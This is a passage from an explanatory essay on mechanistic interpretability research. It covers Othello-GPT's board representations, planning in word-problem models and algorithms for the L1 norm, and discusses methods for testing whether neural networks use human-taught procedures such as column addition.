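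Later research strengthens the evidence that the network represents a board. Linear probes use 192 directions, one for each combination of a square and its contents. In *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026) found that they could build these directions from one set of representations for the 64 squares and another for "mine", "theirs" and "empty". The square representations reflect the board's rows and columns, although the network never received a map of the board. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and concluded that all seven learned the layout of the board.

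The relative labels also work in games with other rules. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on variants of Othello, including one in which players remove trapped discs instead of flipping them. Some networks learned two games at once and represented both boards in much the same way. The researchers could edit a network's representation of the board in one game almost as well with a probe trained on the other game as with a probe trained on the same game.

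### General rules or many special cases

A person learns one rule for trapping discs and applies it anywhere on the board, but Othello-GPT seems to use many local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes a neuron, discovered in earlier research, that activates when a player has just moved to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied. It then marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". This rule works only in that part of the board, so the network needs other neurons elsewhere.

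Singh and colleagues used decision trees to search for more such rules. Each tree predicts a neuron's activity from a short series of questions about the board. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The other neurons may follow longer rules, or no rules of this kind.

The researchers also switched off the neurons for particular patterns, such as a diagonal that makes a certain move legal. The move's probability fell by an average of 5.7 percentage points when that pattern made it legal, and by 3.1 points when a different pattern did. The neurons do some of what their rules describe, but the network must have other ways of finding legal moves.

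The order of steps doesn't match the human one either. People update the board after every move, using the previous board. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer can't do this unless it has as many layers as the game has moves, and Othello-GPT has only eight layers for up to 60 moves. In the second half of the game, it often computes the correct legal moves in an earlier layer than the full board. They suggest that simpler clues may be enough to find legal moves by then, because few squares are empty and more of the empty ones are legal.

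In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found that the total probability Othello-GPT gives to illegal moves is low at first but rises to 7.1% by move 58. Li's group reported a much lower figure, 0.01%, because they counted only illegal top predictions. Probes could distinguish three kinds of illegal move: moves onto occupied squares, moves that trap nothing and moves that only the other player could make. But Cao and colleagues did not test whether the network uses these distinctions.

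They also describe research by Vafa and colleagues on a version of the network trained on championship games. This version could accept a move after one opening and reject the same move after another, even though both openings led to the same board. The version trained on random games did not do this, so the evidence for an internal board depends partly on the training data.

The Othello network represents a board like the one people picture, once the labels are right, but its procedure matches theirs poorly. It doesn't build up the board move by move, and it finds legal moves at least partly by recognising local patterns.

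### Working back from the question

Suppose a problem says that X = 3 + 2, E = 3 + X and Y = X + 2, and asks for Y. People usually work back from the question, so they see that Y depends on X, calculate X first, and skip E. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Physics of Language Models*, a study of how a language model solves word problems of this kind.

They trained a model similar to GPT-2 on computer-generated problems about quantities such as the number of backpacks in a school. The sentences came in random order, and many of the quantities were irrelevant. All the arithmetic was modulo 23, which kept the numbers small. The worked solutions in the training data included only the quantities needed for the answer, each after the ones it depended on.

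The model solved 99% of new problems of the same kind and also did well on problems that needed more steps than any it had trained on. It almost never calculated unnecessary quantities. To do this, it has to identify the necessary ones before it writes its first step.

Ye and colleagues looked for this planning with six probes based on how people solve problems. The probes tested whether a quantity was necessary, whether it depended on another, whether the model had already calculated it, what its value was, whether the model could calculate it next, and whether it was both necessary and ready to calculate. As a check, they trained the same probes on a network with random weights, and the probes did much worse.

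Before the model had written anything, a probe could identify the necessary quantities with at least 94% accuracy. Accuracy was still at least 89% when the researchers replaced the question with a different one about the same problem. During the solution, the model also tracked which quantities it had calculated and which it could calculate next. A person would use the same intermediate quantities, but would probably write some of them down.

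The order of steps was different. A probe could detect which quantities depended on which with about 99% accuracy, even before the question appeared. In the small example, this would include E's dependence on X, which someone working back from Y has no reason to notice. The training solutions never included such dependencies.

Models may work them out early partly to prepare for a question that comes after the problem, but this can't be the whole explanation, because the probes did almost as well on models that always saw the question first. Ye and colleagues describe working them out early as a skill beyond what the model needed to fit its training data.

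The probes also helped explain the model's mistakes. When the model calculated something unnecessary, the probe had usually classed that quantity as necessary before the model started writing. When it tried to calculate a quantity too early, the probes often indicated that the quantity was ready to be calculated. These results connect the internal plan to the written solution, though less directly than an intervention would.

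Deeper models solved longer problems. A model with 16 layers did better than one with four, even though the four-layer model was twice as large. Ye and colleagues attribute this to planning, which takes several internal steps even when the model writes out all its calculations.

### Three ways to add absolute values

The oscillator, Othello and word-problem studies all tested for quantities the researchers had chosen in advance. In *Generating Interpretable Networks Using Hypernetworks*, Liao, Liu and Tegmark (2023) expected one algorithm and found two more. The task was to compute the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values in a list. For 3, −4 and 2, a person drops the minus sign and adds 3, 4 and 2 to get 9.

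They expected networks to do almost the same, using a pair of ReLU neurons for each absolute value, as in the Pizza algorithm. The researchers called this the double-sided algorithm. But the most common algorithm in their experiments, which they named the pudding algorithm, uses a different formula:

|*x*₁| + … + |*x*ₙ| = (*x*₁ + … + *x*ₙ) + 2(ReLU(−*x*₁) + … + ReLU(−*x*ₙ))

The ordinary sum of the same list is 1. The −4 lowered this sum by 4 when it should have raised it by 4, so adding 8 corrects it to 9. The networks also used the mirror image of this method, which starts from the positive numbers.

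| Algorithm | Calculation for 3, −4, 2 | Neurons needed for *n* numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Double-sided | 3 + 4 + 2 = 9 | 2*n* |
| Pudding | 1 + 2 × 4 = 9 | *n* + 1 |
| Convexity | Many random combinations of the three numbers, which add up to roughly 9 | No fixed number |

The convexity algorithm relies on the L1 norm growing in every direction away from zero. Each neuron responds to a random combination of the inputs, and together the neurons roughly reproduce this shape. Networks always learned this algorithm first, and some later switched to one of the other two. The double-sided algorithm was the most accurate but the hardest to learn.

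Only the double-sided algorithm computes the same intermediate quantities as the human method, because it takes each absolute value before adding. The pudding algorithm adds the original numbers and then corrects the total, and the convexity algorithm doesn't treat the numbers separately. Liao and colleagues discovered the unexpected methods by drawing each network as a diagram and looking for symmetries. A probe for the final sum would not have distinguished the three algorithms, because they all produce it.

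However, a second network, called a hypernetwork, generated these networks' weights, and the researchers designed it to favour simple, regular patterns. A network trained in the usual way was more accurate, but its weights were too messy to interpret with confidence. The researchers' best guess is that it used a more complicated version of the pudding algorithm, with several neurons for some inputs and other neurons that corrected the total.

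## Taught methods as a source of hypotheses

Liao and colleagues expected networks to add up absolute values in one way and found two other ways. If they had tested only for the human method, they could have rejected it for many networks without learning what those networks did instead. Researchers who start from a taught method run the same risk, and they can also wrongly conclude that a network uses the method. But they need an initial hypothesis, and a taught method has some practical advantages.

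### What a taught method supplies

One way to explain a network is to propose an algorithm and then search for the parts that carry it out. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, call this strategy "what-then-where" and point out that nobody has a systematic way to choose which algorithms to test. Even tiny tasks have many candidates. For XOR on two binary digits, Méloux and colleagues counted 56 formulas that combine AND, OR and NOT in at most three levels.

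A taught method shortens the list of hypotheses with almost no effort. It also has named intermediate quantities, and a short program can calculate their values for any input. This provides the labelled data that a probe needs, such as a million sums marked by whether the units column carries.

Researchers can then ask whether the network represents the quantity. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives three conditions for this, adapted from Jacqueline Harding. The network's activity has to contain information about the quantity, the network has to use that information, and copying in activity from another input has to make the network misrepresent the quantity. For a carry, this means that a probe can read it, removing it causes errors in sums that need it, and copying it into a sum without a carry makes the network wrongly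 add 1.

Taught methods also lead to predictions that can fail. Column addition did not predict which of GPT-J's answers would be 10 too low, and Euclid's algorithm did not predict that the number base would matter to Charton's networks. Charton's result suggested a better hypothesis, that the networks use last digits.

### Searching for familiar concepts

*Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) argues that human-labelled probes give a biased sample of what networks represent. To train a probe, researchers name a property, such as truthfulness, and collect examples with and without it, so they can only find properties that someone has already named. Even when they search without labels, they usually judge the results by whether people can describe them.

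Networks could organise information in an enormous number of ways, yet researchers keep finding familiar concepts. The paper calls this a "Fermi paradox of distributional semantics", after the question, attributed to Enrico Fermi, of why nobody has seen aliens in such a large universe. Pierucci and colleagues suggest that the pattern may reflect where researchers have looked.

They support the argument by noting that a network with *N* possible internal states has 2<sup>*N*</sup> possible yes-or-no distinctions between them, far more than people could describe concisely. But they accept that most of these distinctions are arbitrary, so the count doesn't show that any trained network uses one that people can't describe. Their examples of such distinctions are hypothetical, such as a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a deceptive cadence in music and a late branch in a computer program,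 which "expectation violation" would describe only roughly.

Research on arithmetic and games supports a milder version of the argument. Quirke and colleagues found an "uncertain" carry that has no equivalent in column addition. Networks that multiply seemed to use every frequency until Nguyen reordered the numbers, and linear probes for black and white discs missed much of Othello-GPT's board. In each case, researchers found a better description using ideas that people already had. This is only slightly reassuring, because a list of successes would probably leave out any representation that nobody could describe.

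Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" only for concepts that a network relies on but that nobody could translate into human terms. Discrete logarithms are not part of ordinary lessons on multiplication, but they are not alien in this sense, because people can learn them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand everything, or at least most things, that matter to a network's behaviour. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and offer no argument that it is true. If it is false, hypotheses from mathematics will miss alien concepts, just as hypotheses from teaching will.

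Researchers can't avoid the bias by starting with no assumptions, either. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of sparse autoencoders, which divide a network's activity into features without human labels. Researchers who use them still assume that only a few features are active at a time and that each corresponds to a direction in the activity.

Pierucci and colleagues recommend first looking for structures inside the network that recur and that change its behaviour when altered, then asking what those structures mean. Researchers can combine this approach with a taught method by first testing for carries, then examining the activity that carries do not explain.

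Human assumptions can also limit how researchers train networks. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, analysed hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human terms for language models were common and increasingly so. They think the assumptions behind these terms are often useful but may be restrictive, such as the assumption that models must reason in natural language. Multiplication illustrates their point, since a model got most answers right without written steps when Satariyan and colleagues put blank spaces between the digits.

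### A match among many methods

Once a network's circuit is known, it is easy to find a taught method that resembles it. Schools teach pupils to estimate sums by rounding and to check answers by looking at the last digits. Claude 3.5 Haiku combines an estimate with a last digit to add 36 and 59, so someone could say that teaching predicted its circuit. Similarly, the circular slide rule resembles multiplication modulo a prime, and lattice multiplication resembles the network that Bai and colleagues studied.

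Some matches will occur by accident. Suppose a task has ten taught methods, and each has a 10% chance of resembling a network that doesn't use it. If these chances are independent, the probability of at least one accidental match is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%.

Researchers can reduce this problem by choosing one method in advance, such as the one pupils spend most time on, or by keeping all ten methods and dividing the prior between them. If they think there is a 20% chance that the network uses one of the ten, and that all ten are equally likely, each method starts at 2% and needs much stronger evidence than a method that started at 20%.

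Even if a network's algorithm is matched to a taught method only after the algorithm is found, the match can gain support by predicting something new. If Haiku adds by combining an estimate with a last digit, then disrupting one should leave the other intact. Ameisen and colleagues disrupted the last-digit path and found that the estimate stayed intact. But they based the test on their diagram of the circuit, so the result is better evidence for the diagram than for teaching as a source of predictions.

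### Several algorithms for one network

Choosing a method in advance does not help if other methods would also pass the tests. Méloux and colleagues showed how easily this can happen with a network trained to compute XOR. You can compute XOR by checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. You can also check whether the first is 1 and the second is not, or the second is 1 and the first is not. Both methods are correct, but they use different intermediate values.

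The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so the researchers could test every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. On average, they could interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways. They also took two candidate algorithms and searched for places where the network might carry them out. Both algorithms fitted the network, in 159 ways in total, and all 159 passed every intervention.

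The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer interpretations, though the number no longer clearly fell after four gates.

Addition has many more possible inputs than XOR, and a wrong explanation could fail on any of them. But Méloux and colleagues found the same problem in a larger network. They trained it to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

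If researchers want only to predict or control a network, Méloux and colleagues say, any explanation that lets them do so may be good enough, even if others fit too. That doesn't settle whether a network uses a carry, because two explanations can work equally well when only one of them includes a carry. For such questions, Méloux and colleagues suggest using several kinds of test and stricter criteria, including a requirement to justify leaving out parts of the network.

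Interventions can also succeed too easily if the map between the algorithm and the network is too flexible. To replace a carry, researchers need a map that specifies which activity in the network corresponds to it. Feucht and colleagues used a linear map, which selects directions in the activity. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any algorithm for a task can be mapped perfectly to any network that solves it. The proof assumes, among other conditions, that every layer keeps enough information to distinguish all the inputs.

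Sutter and colleagues could map an algorithm for a task to language models that couldn't do the task. In one example, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to name Juana. The algorithm records the order in which the names appear, then uses it to choose the answer. When the map was a neural network, interventions produced the predicted name 100% of the time in models with random weights. Those models had learned nothing, so the success must have come from fitting the map.

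Two further results suggest how to detect the problem. The flexible map failed when Sutter and colleagues tested it on names it had not been trained on. Linear maps were nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, and their success rose roughly as the model learned the task. However, linear maps sometimes succeeded more often than the model answered correctly, so they too may add something the model lacks. Sutter and colleagues say they have no principled way to decide how complicated a map should be.

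By this standard, the evidence from Feucht and colleagues is fairly strong, because they limited their linear search to a few dimensions and its results carried over between calendar questions and ordinary sums. Dalton's search for carries used far more dimensions, so even a high success rate would have been harder to interpret.

### Several mechanisms at once

Several explanations may also fit because a network contains several mechanisms. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* describes an experiment on GPT-2 from *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026). Researchers searched for a small set of connections that could perform a task with all the others masked, then repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections. In twenty searches, they found multiple circuits with little overlap. Three connections seemed to form a common core, but the model could still perform the task without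 any one of them.

Finding one circuit therefore doesn't rule out others. The paper defines the "localisation fallacy" as concluding that a model has no sound way to solve a problem because a circuit found earlier is inactive. The "heuristic exclusion fallacy" is finding a rough heuristic and concluding that the answer can't come from a reliable procedure. Haiku, for example, roughly estimates a sum as part of a method that gives the right answer.

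The same reasoning could protect any hypothesis from being disproved, since someone could always suggest that a network does column addition in a circuit nobody has found. Researchers can avoid this by specifying which sums a mechanism handles and how much of the network's accuracy depends on it. For example, Feucht and colleagues showed that most of Llama's accuracy on addition depended on 28 neurons.

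### Anthropocentric bias

A taught method can be a useful hypothesis about how a network solves a problem, but a poor standard for judging the network. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, use the term *mechanistic chauvinism* for the assumption that a model lacks real competence if its method differs from the human one. They argue that the method should be judged by whether it is general. A table of memorised sums fails on new numbers, whereas an unfamiliar algorithm may add better than people do.

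They also describe *auxiliary oversight*, the mistake of treating every failure as evidence that a model lacks an ability. One of their examples is the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, which still did poorly on unseen sums for a while after developing a general circuit.

Millière and Rathkopf argue that human abilities can serve as an "initial search template" without being a requirement. This answers the possible objection that human thinking is the right standard because language models learn from human text and people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language. They also warn against projecting human methods onto a network, since a feature that researchers can decode sometimes contributes little to what the network does.

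### How much the evidence should change the odds

Researchers can use Bayes' rule to compare a probe with an intervention. The rule multiplies the prior odds of a hypothesis by the probability of the result if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. As an example with invented numbers, suppose researchers think there is a 20% chance that a network uses carries, so the odds are 1 to 4.

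A probe detects carries in 95% of networks that use them, but also in 85% of those that don't, because the digits in the input determine the carry. Detecting carries therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.85, or about 1.12, and raises the probability that a network uses them only from 20% to 22%.

The researchers then copy a carry into sums without one and predict every digit of the new answers. The predictions are correct in 60% of networks that use carries and only 2% of those that don't. The first figure isn't higher because the researchers sometimes choose the wrong place. Success is therefore 30 times as likely if a network uses carries, so it raises the odds that the network uses them from 1:4 to 7.5:1.

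| Result | If the network uses carries | If it doesn't | Ratio | New probability, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe finds carries | 95% | 85% | 1.12 | 22% |
| Probe finds none | 5% | 15% | 0.33 | 8% |
| Intervention works | 60% | 2% | 30 | 88% |
| Intervention fails | 40% | 98% | 0.41 | 9% |

In this example, the probe is more informative when it fails than when it succeeds. A failed intervention lowers the probability of carries to 9% but does not rule them out, so Dalton was right to be cautious about the failed patches in Olmo-3. A very flexible map would make the intervention nearly useless. If the intervention worked in 95% of networks of both kinds, the likelihood ratio would be 1 and the probability would stay at 20%.

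Pierucci and colleagues recommend a fuller version of this calculation, called a Bayes factor. It compares a statistical model in which an intervention has only general effects, such as disrupting the network, with one that also includes an effect specific to the quantity being tested. They say researchers should fix both models and their priors before evaluating the evidence. Otherwise researchers could choose whichever comparison favours their hypothesis.

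### Three sources of hypotheses

Taught methods are one source of hypotheses. Researchers can also use the mathematics of the task or circuits that others have already found.

| Source | What it mainly supplies | A success | A failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | Intermediate quantities and an order of steps | Carries in small transformers that add | Euclid's algorithm in networks that find common divisors |
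| Mathematics of the task | Possible representations | Patterns of +1 and −1 for XOR | Every frequency in a transformer that adds modulo 113 |
| Earlier circuits | Particular operations and where to look for them | Products of waves in a diffusion model | Rotation round the ring of months in Llama |

Taught methods exist for many tasks and are easy to look up, but they contain no information about a network's architecture or training. Mathematics can give reasons for a prediction, as symmetry does for circles, but it is most useful for tasks with a simple structure. Circuits found in earlier work give the most specific predictions, such as the products that Kim, Park and colleagues looked for in the diffusion model.

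Researchers who base hypotheses on earlier circuits also inherit the biases of the first search. If one group looks for waves and finds them, the next group has a reason to look for waves too, and may overlook anything else. The results of Juan and colleagues suggest that a search limited to waves would miss most of what controls the answer in Gemma 4 12B.

The sources of hypotheses are not fully independent, since the clock face and the symmetry of modular addition both suggest representing numbers as points on a circle. Researchers learn more from cases where hypotheses make different predictions. For example, tests based on last digits depend on the number base, while Euclid's algorithm does not.

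### A procedure for testing a taught method

Suppose researchers want to know whether a network that adds three-digit numbers uses column addition. They could proceed as follows.

1. *State the rivals.* The network might instead look only one column to the right for each carry, as the one-layer network described by Quirke and colleagues did, or combine an estimate of the sum with its last digit, as Haiku does. The list should include at least one method that schools don't teach.

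2. *Fix the prediction.* The researchers choose a test for which the rivals predict different answers. In 246 + 155 = 401, the units carry and the tens digits add to 9. In 246 + 151 = 397, nothing carries. They plan to copy the units carry from the first sum into the second. Under column addition, the carry should pass through the tens and change the answer to 407. If the network looks only one column to the right, the tens digit should change but not the hundreds, giving 307. If the copied activity is really an estimate near 401, the answer should stay at 397, the nearest number that ends in 7. The researchers write down these predictions, the success rate they will require and the number of methods they have considered. They use one set of sums to find where the carry might be and another to test it.

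3. *Use controls.* A probe can learn something that merely accompanies the carry. Beckmann and Queloz give the example of a probe for politicians that might detect people or political topics instead. Units that carry tend to be large, so the researchers should include close cases such as 9 + 0 and 5 + 5. They should also try the probe on an untrained network. Li and colleagues found a weak, jumbled version of the Othello board's layout even when they trained probes on random projections of the moves, so some of the layout may have come from the method. If the researchers train a map for the intervention, they should test it on digit pairs that it has not seen.

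4. *Intervene.* The researchers copy the carry and check the whole answer. They compare the result with changes of the same size in random directions, to rule out general disruption. An answer of 397 needs a further test, because it would also result from copying the wrong activity. If the network uses an estimate, copying the estimate from a sum of 451 should change 397 to 447.

5. *Report what is unexplained.* The researchers give the share of sums for which the prediction failed, and the accuracy that remains when they remove the proposed circuit. They also report any other circuits or algorithms that passed the same tests. If the carry intervention works on 70% of the sums, they should say that they don't know how the network handles the other 30%, and look for another mechanism in those sums first.
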